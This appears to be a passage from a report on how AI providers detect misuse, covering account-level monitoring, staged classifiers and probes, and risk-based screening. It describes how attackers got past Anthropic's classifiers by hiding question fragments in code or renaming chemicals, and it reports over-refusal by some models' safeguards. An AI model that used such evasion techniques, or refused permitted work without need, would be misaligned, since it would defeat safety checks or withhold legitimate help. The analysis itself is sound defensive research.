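Several studies have measured what a provider gains by looking beyond one message or conversation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. Compared with judging prompts one at a time, this raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with one model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller, specially trained one. False positives rose when harmful prompts were a small share of a user's history, as they may well be in practice.

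Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tracked what users had obtained instead of what they seemed to intend. Experts listed the components of each kind of attack, and a model recorded which ones each session had produced. The system combined the components from all of a user's sessions and flagged the user once the set was complete enough. It did not count the same component twice, which removes one source of correlated flags.

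The test set had 336 scenarios, half of them attacks. The others were a mixture of real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Method | Recall | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judging each session alone | 44.6% | 93 | 3 | 96.2% |
| Judging the user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 47 | 7 | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 42 | 6 | 95.5% |

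The gain in recall is large, but precision would be much lower on a real service. Six false alarms in 168 scenarios is a rate of 3.6%, which on the invented service would mean about 360,000 false flags for 75 dangerous accounts. The test is also too small to show whether Magnet raises more false alarms than the session-by-session method, because the two differed by only three cases. It covered only phishing and incendiary devices, for which the experts had already written lists.

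Looking across accounts can also help. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of simulated cyberattack campaigns, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor. Both wrongly stopped 1.47% of harmless conversations. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large, and real traffic is likely to contain a far smaller share of attacks than the simulation did.

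During two months of testing by people trying to defeat that monitor, ambiguous cases also stayed in the groups for too long and caused many false positives. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and gave the language model only the most suspicious cases in each group. They did not use time decay, which would be another possible solution.

Anthropic has used a simpler method in practice. As Sumers and colleagues describe it, a model summarizes each of a user's interactions in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), then summarizes hundreds of those summaries to describe the overall pattern. A human reviewer checks the result against the original exchanges before the company acts. When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm. There is no published figure for how much misuse the method finds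 that message-level classifiers miss. A related Anthropic tool analyzes many users' conversations together. In *Clio* (2024), the company reported using it to detect coordinated misuse that was invisible in individual conversations.

### Linking accounts to one operator

If a provider judges each account separately, it can miss an operator who uses several, or one who returns after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with a second ChatGPT account. Investigators look for what accounts share, such as a payment card, device, internet address or habit. In the campaigns described earlier to copy Claude's abilities, Anthropic noticed that accounts it attributed to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek sent synchronized traffic. Technical data from another group of accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. Anthropic checked the timing of a third campaign against the public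 product plans of its suspected operator, MiniMax.

Linking accounts to one operator also has a base-rate problem. Suppose investigators start with one dangerous account and search for others with the same unusual device settings. If an unrelated account has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing those settings, a search of ten million accounts should produce about ten coincidental matches. If the operator has two other accounts, only two of the roughly 12 matches will be correct.

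Further clues narrow the search quickly if they are independent. A second clue that unrelated accounts share one time in 1,000 would reduce the expected number of coincidental matches from ten to 0.01. But colleagues in an office may share a payment card, an internet address and a laptop model because they work together, so those three matches are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Internet addresses are especially unreliable for linking accounts. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, explains that one address can represent hundreds or thousands of people, because internet providers short of addresses make customers share them. In data from the internet company Cloudflare, an average of 7% of requests from shared addresses looked automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses, yet website owners limited traffic from the shared ones three times as often. Sharing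 is most common in parts of Africa and Asia, so an AI provider that linked accounts by address would make more of its mistakes there.

When a provider wrongly links accounts, one mistaken judgment affects many people. Suppose it bans a whole group whenever it judges one member dangerous, and each harmless account has a one-in-1,000 chance of being misjudged. In a group of 60, each member's chance of losing access rises from 0.1% to about 6%.

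Uncertainty also grows with each link between accounts. If investigators are 90% sure that an account is dangerous and 80% sure that the same person controls another, the link supports at most 72% confidence that a dangerous person controls both. A second link of the same strength lowers this to 58%. A link is therefore a good reason to review an account but rarely enough to ban it.

### The August 2026 influence-campaign investigation

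OpenAI's investigation of a Russian influence campaign shows how a team can use different kinds of evidence to get from one lead to a network. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI traced the posts to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Russian and told the model to hide signs of their native language.

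The investigators then examined the institute. Of 36 articles they sampled from its website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, and some of the copies named the wrong author. One article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of a former German governing coalition, which suggested that someone had machine-translated the text from a Slavic language.

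One of the users also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente, which criticized Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, aimed at audiences in five countries, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels. The logo and summary requests, which would be unremarkable from almost anyone else, became significant because the same user was also promoting the institute, and because some of the channels shared the institute's posts.

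These clues are persuasive together because they come from different sources. A hundred more posts promoting the institute would have added much less than the copied articles or the shared Telegram channel. But OpenAI said it could not determine how the users in Russia were related to a handful of real people in Israel who appeared to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. Some of those people may have known nothing about the campaign.

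### When an account is not a person

Even a correct judgment about an account can be wrong about the people who use it, because several people may share it. In a family's account, a teenager's crime novel and a parent's questions about hunting rifles may look like one person's plan. Resellers make the problem much larger. Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed requests from unrelated customers with those of a laboratory copying Claude. The operator was breaking the rules, but a reviewer who assumed that one of these accounts belonged to a single person would attribute different customers' requests to the same person.

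Business accounts carry the opposite risk, that the provider will treat many people as one. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts that employees of Belo, which NDTV describes as an Argentine financial technology firm, used for their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo regained access after 15 hours and that the suspension was apparently a false positive. Anthropic's notice did not specify which rule Belo had supposedly broken, so it is unclear whether the error began with one employee's account or with a judgment about the whole firm.

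Judging an account is harder when a business builds a product on a provider's model, because the provider may see thousands of the product's users as one customer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that these businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each user but doesn't reveal their name. OpenAI can then suspend one person's access instead of the whole organization's. Microsoft similarly offers businesses an abuse score for each of their users.

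Identifiers make it possible to judge people separately, but those judgments can still be wrong. OpenAI doesn't require businesses to supply identifiers, and if a business assigned the same one to several people, they would again be judged together. Mistakes can also be hard to undo. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers GPT-5, states that the company cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

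## Passing cases through cheap and then costly checks

The invented service's detector flags 19,890 accounts a month, but its staff can review only 1,000. Raising the threshold shortens the queue but misses more of the dangerous accounts. The service could also put a second automated check between the detector and the staff. With staged checks, a provider runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier one only on what the cheap check flags. People usually do the last and most expensive check.

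### What a second check adds

Suppose the second check is a large language model that reads a flagged account's recent conversations in full. It keeps the flag on 90% of the dangerous accounts it checks, 2% of the low-harm violators and 1% of the compliant accounts.

| | All accounts | After the detector | After the second check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Low-harm violation | 200,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
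| Compliant | 9,799,900 | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 19,890 | 379 |
| Share dangerous | 0.001% | 0.45% | 21% |

The staff can now review every remaining case, and about one in five is dangerous. They would find 81 dangerous accounts in a month, compared with 39 if the service had only raised the detector's threshold.

After the detector flags an account, the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 220. The second check keeps 90% of the dangerous accounts and about 1.5% of the other flagged accounts, so its likelihood ratio is about 60. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio, as Bayes' rule requires, gives odds of about 1 to 3.7 for the accounts that remain.

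Staging also makes an expensive check affordable. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per account, the costly one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check passes on a share *e* of accounts, then:

$$\text{average cost per account} = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

If the detector costs a tenth of a cent per account and the second check costs 50 cents, running the second check on everyone would cost $5 million a month. Running it only on the accounts the detector flags would cost about $10,000, plus $10,000 for the detector.

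### When both checks make the same mistake

These gains depend on the second check recognizing minor violators whom the detector mistook for dangerous people. Suppose instead that both checks react to the same thing, such as alarming vocabulary, and the second check keeps 20% of the low-harm violators. It then passes on 81 dangerous accounts, 2,000 low-harm violators and 98 compliant accounts, so 3.7% of the 2,179 cases are dangerous. If the staff reviewed 1,000 of them at random, they would find about 37 dangerous accounts, slightly fewer than with a higher detector threshold and no second check.

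A team can easily overlook this problem in testing. Suppose it tries the second check on a random sample of low-harm violators and finds that the check keeps only 1% of them. Across the service, 1% is 2,000 accounts. If all 2,000 are among the 10,000 that the detector flags, the second check will keep 20% of the low-harm violators it actually sees. The team would expect 100 of them in the final queue and get 2,000. With *L* for a low-harm violation, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ for flags from the detector and the second check, the correct calculation is:

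$$P(F_1 \text{ and } F_2 \mid L) = P(F_1 \mid L)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1, L)$$

The last term is the second check's error rate on accounts the detector has already flagged, so the team has to measure it on those accounts.

The second check is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes if it has different information. A bigger classifier that reads the same message and learned from the same examples will probably be wrong about the same novelists. A classifier that also sees the rest of the conversation or the payment record has a better chance of telling them apart from attackers. Using another company's model may not be enough. The survey by Kath and colleagues describes research in which LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, two chatbots trained with human feedback, labeled too much text as abusive across several datasets and prompts. Many of those false alarms would remain if one model checked the other.

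### Losing cases along the way

Each stage loses some dangerous accounts. Two checks that each keep 90% of the dangerous accounts that reach them have a combined recall of 81%, and a third would lower it to 73%. Later checks can't recover accounts the detector missed, so even with a perfect second check, the invented service could find at most 90 of its 100 dangerous accounts.

A provider that adds a second check should therefore usually loosen the first. When staff read the detector's flags directly, the best threshold produced about 1,000 flags. With a second check that keeps the same share of each class, staff would receive 54 dangerous accounts under the stricter threshold from the earlier comparison and 81 under the looser one.

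The first check can be too loose. A detector that flags 97% of dangerous accounts might also flag 20% of low-harm violators and 1% of compliant users, or about 138,000 accounts in all. The second check would send nearly 1,900 of these to the staff, including 87 dangerous ones. The staff would again have too many cases, and if they reviewed 1,000 at random, they would find only about 47 dangerous accounts.

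A detector with high average recall can still miss most cases in a severe category. If five of the 100 dangerous accounts belonged to people developing biological weapons, the detector could miss three of those five and still catch 90% overall. A provider can check for such a severe category separately, using a detector that flags almost anything on the subject, followed by a specialized second check. It can also send some cases straight to an expert. The cost-based rule supports this because, if a category of misuse could do 100 times as much harm, a review is worthwhile at about a hundredth of the usual probability.

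### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses staged checks to decide whether to block Claude's replies. These checks judge a single exchange rather than an account, but the same arithmetic applies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version without stages, in which one classifier read the user's input and another read Claude's output. The system increased the computation needed for a reply by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

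Attackers later found ways to make the question and the answer each look harmless on its own. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Others told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. The researchers responded with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the earlier pair of classifiers but took 50% more compute to run.

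To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front of a newer version of the large one. The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange and passed about 10% of traffic on to the large one. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the staged system costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from there.

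The researchers achieved that saving by replacing the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model writing the reply. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

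The probe also supplies information that a text classifier doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with one text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The final system therefore averages the scores from both stages instead of replacing the probe's score with the text classifier's.

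The probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests. That would be a serious fault if the probe blocked replies by itself, but as a first stage it only sends those requests for another check.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

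| Design | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, so the reduction in refusals may be closer to a third. The final system also refused slightly more queries than the two designs before it.

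The final system's vulnerability rate is based on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. If that system had been as vulnerable as the one before it, testers would have found at most one successful attack nearly half the time. Still, nobody in the final test found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the system refused about one in 110 of those. If each message on the invented service counted as one exchange, the same rates would produce 27.5 million second checks and 250,000 refusals a month. A computer can block that many replies, but people could not review them all. The refusal rate doesn't measure precision, because it combines correct and mistaken refusals. An attack test doesn't measure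 recall among real users, who may be less skilled or persistent than the testers.

### Summaries for reviewers

Anthropic's summaries of a user's activity, described earlier, also split review into stages, because a reviewer reads the summary before the original exchanges. Kath and colleagues report that online platforms also use language models to summarize long comment threads and video transcripts, and to draft explanations of moderators' decisions.

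A summary can cause a case to be missed, just as a classifier can. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which language models often softened or left out the offensive words when explaining why a post was toxic. If a model did the same when summarizing an account, a reviewer might dismiss the account without opening the exchange that showed misuse. Reviewers are more likely to catch an exaggerated summary than a falsely reassuring one, because the exaggerated one gives them a reason to check the original exchanges.

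### OpenAI's topic classifiers and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that first scan every conversation to see whether it concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. This is easier than deciding whether the conversation is harmful. If any classifier flags it, a reasoning model identifies which kind of threat the reply falls under, if any, and blocks the reply if the risk is high.

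Topic is a sensible basis for a first check. A request for help with a biological weapon is nearly always about biology, so the classifiers can have high recall without assessing the user's intentions. They will also flag many students and scientists, but the only immediate consequence is a second check. Some of the classifiers use the model's internal activity, which gives the system another way to detect a disguised request.

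OpenAI uses these checks to judge accounts as well as replies. If an account reaches a set risk level, the company may send it for deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer.

The model can also refuse a request. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". Refusals and classifiers are parallel layers, so either can stop a reply on its own. Adding a layer raises recall but also adds false positives. Adding a stage, which rechecks the cases an earlier stage flagged, has the opposite effect. Layers and stages both work better when the checks make different mistakes.

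Older figures for ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, show how much independence could matter. According to the forum post *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*, OpenAI reported that the model's training prevented bad outputs for 88% of inputs in one test, and that a monitor scored 84% on a different test. If both rates applied to the same attacks and the misses were independent, 1.9% of attacks would get past both layers. If the monitor instead missed every attack that the model failed to refuse, 12% would get past both. The tests used different inputs, so it's unclear from these figures which result is closer to the truth.

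Testing only the complete system can miss a weakness in one layer that another layer covers. The biosecurity group SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's newer model that, with the biology classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Every version with the full safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

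SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore missed about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many benign ones. If 1% of requests were harmful, the share of refused requests that were harmful would fall from 40% with Sol to 15% with Astra. The extra refusals may be worthwhile for blocking more dangerous answers, but they make a single refusal weaker evidence against the person who asked.

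OpenAI tested its monitoring system on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline examples from real traffic, conversations from its own investigations and synthetic examples. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating precision in ordinary use.

### General models and specialized detectors

A provider also has to decide what kind of model to use at each stage. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared general language models with products sold or released specifically to screen prompts. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 ordinary prompts, ranging from benign to harmful, and more than 5,000 that use jailbreak techniques. The researchers simply asked each general model whether a prompt was harmful. These are some of the results:

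| System | Type | Direct harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialized | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera | Specialized | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialized | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
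| LLM Guard | Specialized | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper labels the two detection columns the other way around, apparently by mistake, since its separate results for direct requests average 66.5% for Lakera and almost zero for LLM Guard.

All six general models in the study scored higher overall than the five specialized systems. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard seem to detect the form of a jailbreak rather than the harm in a request, so they missed nearly all harmful requests that were stated plainly. Either would be a very poor first check by itself, because the cases it missed would never reach the later checks. NeMo, the best of the specialized systems, was built on a general model, GPT-3.5.

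Despite this result, a general model makes more sense as a second check than as a check on every message. At GPT-4's false-positive rate, the invented service's 500 million monthly messages would produce about 7.5 million false flags. The true rate may be higher, since GPT-4 helped to label the prompts and people checked its labels only for the borderline and harmful ones. A second check may be useful even when the same model wrote the reply, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it separately classified as harmful.

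Later studies, however, suggest that extra training for the task can help when the system starts with a capable model. In the comparison by Ovalle and colleagues, the specialized classifier Iris caught far more harmful requests than the general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the same false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a model's internal activity outperformed a language model reading the text.

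This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Mariaccia and colleagues regarded Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as an example of the general approach, because Anthropic makes them by further training general language models. The weak products in BELLS mostly matched familiar patterns. The combined evidence favors training a capable model for the task, though developers ran many of the later tests on their own systems. BELLS couldn't include the systems that large AI companies use internally, and it covered only single prompts, not conversations.

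### Anthropic's pause over its classifiers

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches and would last until the classifiers improved.

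The statement Johnson quotes confirms that there was a shortfall, but it doesn't give the classifiers' recall, false-positive rate or precision, the standard they failed to meet, or the kind of misuse involved. The favorable results from January 2026 concerned weapons of mass destruction and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are consistent with a later problem involving cybersecurity or a stronger model.

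Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers missed too many dangerous requests or would have blocked too many harmless ones at the threshold Anthropic wanted. Missing too many dangerous requests might call for a better first stage, and too many false alarms might call for a better second stage.

Classifiers can also become inadequate because AI models become more capable. If a new model doubled the amount by which AI raises an attack's chance of success, each dangerous account that a provider missed would do twice as much expected harm. The invented service misses 19 of its 100 dangerous accounts. To keep the expected harm from missed accounts at its previous level, it could miss no more than nine, which requires a recall of at least 91%. It could not reach that even with a perfect second check, because its detector catches only 90% of dangerous accounts.

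## Screening everyone or only those at higher risk

The hypothetical service runs its detector on all ten million accounts, although nearly all of them are harmless. It could instead screen only a group in which dangerous accounts are more common. Doctors face the same choice between testing a whole population for a disease and testing only the people most likely to have it.

### How medicine judges a screening program

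Health authorities considering whether to screen for a disease still use ten criteria that J. M. G. Wilson and G. Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. Each criterion has a rough counterpart in misuse detection.

| Criterion for a disease | Counterpart for misuse |
|---|---|
| It is an important health problem | The misuse does serious harm |
| An accepted treatment exists | Acting on the account prevents some of the harm |
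| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment exist | Staff can examine the flags and respond |
| It has a recognizable early stage | Preparations are visible before the attack |
| A suitable test exists | The detector has adequate recall and few false positives |
| People find the test acceptable | Users accept the monitoring |
| Doctors understand how the disease develops | The provider knows how often suspicious activity leads to harm |
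| A policy settles whom to treat | Rules settle which accounts to act on |
| The cost is reasonable beside other medical spending | The cost is reasonable beside other ways to prevent the harm |
| Screening continues over time | Detection continues as users and methods change |

Misuse that takes months to prepare fits these criteria best. If someone asks a single question an hour before an attack, there is hardly any early stage to find, so even a perfect detector would achieve little. The criterion about how cases develop is the hardest for a provider to meet, because it can't leave a serious plot alone to see what happens. Doctors can sometimes learn how a disease develops by monitoring patients who put off treatment.

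Doctors also calculate the number needed to screen, which is how many people they must test to prevent one death or other bad outcome:

$$\text{number needed to screen} = \frac{1}{\text{risk without screening} - \text{risk with screening}}$$

If five in 1,000 unscreened people die of a disease and four in 1,000 screened people do, the number is 1,000.

For the invented service, the bad outcome is a successful attack. With both automated checks running, staff find 81 dangerous accounts a month. If each were like the account in the expected-harm example, closing them would prevent about 0.4 attacks (81 × 0.02 × 0.25), so the service would have to screen about 25 million accounts to prevent one attack. Screening that many people to prevent one bad outcome would be impractical in medicine, but screening an account costs so little that each prevented attack would cost less than $100,000 in computing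 and reviewers' time, compared with $100 million of harm.

### Overdiagnosis

A screening test can correctly find a disease that would never have hurt the patient, such as a tumor that grows so slowly that the patient would have died of something else first. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. Unlike a false positive, an overdiagnosis is correct, but the treatment does only harm.

Overdiagnosis is easier to see in a whole population than in individual patients, since nobody knows what a treated patient's tumor would have done if left alone. Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues point out in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* that early breast cancers became more common after mammography arrived, with no matching decline in later-stage disease. If every early cancer would have become advanced, finding more of them early should have reduced the number of later-stage cancers.

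The equivalent for an AI provider is a user who is planning an attack but would have given up or failed anyway. In the example, an attack has a 5% chance of success even with AI's help, so 95 of every 100 dangerous accounts would never lead to a successful one. That is a weak reason to leave them open, because needless surgery seriously injures a patient, while someone who was seriously planning an attack has little ground to complain about losing a chatbot. But the provider shouldn't count bans as attacks prevented, since 81 bans a month would look like 81 successes when the true figure was 0.4. If bans keep rising and serious incidents don't fall, the provider should suspect that many of the extra bans, like the extra early cancers, are cases that would never have caused serious harm.

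The complaint is stronger when the provider can't establish what the user intended. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biological research that could have helped to develop weapons. Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts as a result. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic does not know whether the researchers were trying to make a deadly pathogen. They had broken its rules by evading its regional restrictions and hiding the purpose of their work. It may never become clear whether the bans prevented any harm.

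### Why misuse is not like a disease

The comparison with medicine fails mainly because diseases don't adapt to the test. Mammograms detect much the same share of breast cancers from one year to the next, but attackers can find out what triggers a flag and avoid it. A provider therefore has to keep retesting its detectors, and any group it singles out for closer attention will change once people learn how it chose them.

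Adaptation can also help the provider. Some would-be attackers may give up if they expect to be caught, a deterrent effect that cancer screening doesn't have. A count of accounts found would not include this benefit.

Medical screening mostly benefits the person tested, and a woman offered a mammogram can weigh its benefits against its harms and decline. Monitoring on an AI service mainly protects other people, and a user can refuse it only by leaving the service. The provider therefore needs a stronger justification for the burden it imposes.

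### The WISDOM trial

Esserman and colleagues compared the two approaches to screening in a trial called WISDOM, whose main results appeared in December 2025. They randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or to risk-based screening, and followed them for a median of 5.1 years.

In the risk-based group, the researchers estimated each woman's chance of developing breast cancer within five years. They used nine genes, a score combining many small genetic differences, and a standard model that includes factors such as breast density. They advised the 2% of women at highest risk to have a scan every six months, alternating mammograms with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They recommended annual mammograms to the next 8% and mammograms every two years to 63%. They advised the remaining 27%, mostly low-risk women in their forties, to delay screening until they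 turned 50 or their risk rose.

The trial showed that risk-based screening did not lead to meaningfully more advanced cancers (stage IIB or higher), but it did not show a reduction in biopsies, which was its other main goal.

| | Risk-based | Annual | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advanced cancers | 21 | 31 | 0.62 (0.35–1.12) |
| All cancers | 260 | 263 | 1.03 (0.87–1.23) |
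| Biopsies | 1,029 | 943 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) |
| Mammograms | 32,332 | 34,751 | 0.92 (0.90–0.93) |
| MRI scans | 891 | 589 | 1.49 (1.34–1.66) |

The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 50 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 women a year. This was generous, since the annual group's rate was only 48. But the result would have met a much stricter limit, because the interval rules out an increase of more than about 12%.

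The trial doesn't show that risk-based screening is better at preventing advanced cancers. Only 52 such cancers occurred in the whole trial, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Fernandez (2025), in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, an article from the university that coordinated the trial, nonetheless wrote that the approach can lower the risk of advanced cancers.

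Many women also didn't follow the advice. In the first years 45% to 60% kept to their assigned schedule, and later only 20% to 30% did. Women advised to have fewer mammograms often had more than recommended, and those in the annual group often skipped a year. This may explain why biopsies didn't fall. It also weakens the reassuring result about advanced cancers, because two groups that behave alike tend to have similar outcomes whichever policy is better.

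A provider would avoid this problem because it can monitor some users more closely without their cooperation, but most misuse might still come from users outside the higher-risk group. Women in the highest-risk category developed invasive cancer at about five times the average rate, but they were too few to add much to the total. The two higher-risk categories together made up a tenth of the women and had only about a quarter of the invasive cancers, so a program that screened only those women would have missed the other three-quarters.

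### What targeting gains and loses

Suppose the invented service can identify a group of 100,000 accounts, 1% of its total, that includes 70 of the 100 dangerous ones. These might be accounts whose users ask about dangerous pathogens or breaking into networks. The base rate in this group is 0.07%, 70 times the average. The next table shows the results if the service runs its first detector only on this group. The last column assumes that half the group are low-harm violators, whom the detector flags much more often than compliant users.

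| | Everyone | Watched group | Watched group, half low-harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accounts screened | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous accounts flagged | 90 | 63 | 63 |
| Total flags | 19,890 | 261 | 2,613 |
| Precision | 0.45% | 24% | 2.4% |
| Dangerous accounts found in up to 1,000 reviews | 4.5 | 63 | 24 |
| Dangerous accounts not screened | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Targeting raises precision from 0.45% to 24% without any change to the detector. Staff could review every flag and still have 739 reviews left.

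Most of the gain disappears if the group is full of minor violators. A provider could easily pick such a group by accident. For example, it might watch everyone who hides their location, but people do this to get around regional restrictions as well as to conceal crimes. Staff would then find 24 dangerous accounts a month, fewer than the 39 they would find by raising the detector's threshold for the whole service. Before adopting a risk group, a provider should check how many minor violators the group contains as well as how many dangerous accounts.

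The assumption that 1% of accounts include 70% of the dangerous ones is also optimistic. If dangerous accounts were only as concentrated as cancer was in WISDOM, a tenth of all accounts would include 24 of the 100 dangerous ones. Screening that tenth would produce about 2,000 flags, of which only 1.1% would be correct, and would leave the other 76 dangerous accounts unscreened.

The service could keep the loose threshold inside the group and apply the stricter one from earlier to everyone else. In the favorable case, the stricter threshold would flag about 1,500 accounts outside the group, including 18 of the other 30 dangerous ones. Staff could use their 739 spare reviews on a random selection of these flagged accounts and find about nine more dangerous ones, for a total of 72. Under Bayes' rule, group membership is evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 70. It should change how much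 other evidence the provider needs, but it needn't determine whether an account is screened at all.

Targeting makes the least sense for cheap checks. Staff find 81 dangerous accounts when both automated checks run on everyone, and 57 when they run only on the watched group. On the earlier figures, finding the other 24 would avert about $12 million of expected harm and cost less than $40,000 a month in computing and reviews. Targeting saves much more when a step is expensive or intrusive, such as reading whole conversations or asking for a passport.

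### Closer control of hazardous subjects

A provider can define its higher-risk group by what people ask about. Anthropic did this in an extreme form when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The company judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, so its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company accepted many false positives so it could release the model for other subjects without waiting weeks or months for better classifiers.

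In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new classifier still caught everything it was meant to, at most about 15% of the earlier diversions had been necessary under the new rules. Anthropic reports checking that the classifier still generally reacted to harmful requests and to research with both good and bad uses. It gives no recall figure, so any loss of protection is undocumented, unlike the gain for students and doctors. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits on Fable 5, which made the model unusable for professional drug development.

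### Identity checks and verified access

Identity checks are another way to treat some accounts differently. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may have to show a physical government ID, and perhaps take a selfie, when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally asks users for ID and allows no exceptions. Requiring ID makes it harder for users to return after a ban and helps the police identify them, but an ID is weak evidence of what a person intends.

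Verified-access programs ask for more evidence and give something in return. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on its strongest models for security professionals. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | None by default | Two days |
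| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Applicants verify their identity or business and describe their work. For the upper two tiers, organizations must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden to everyone. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, although some organizations are exempt.

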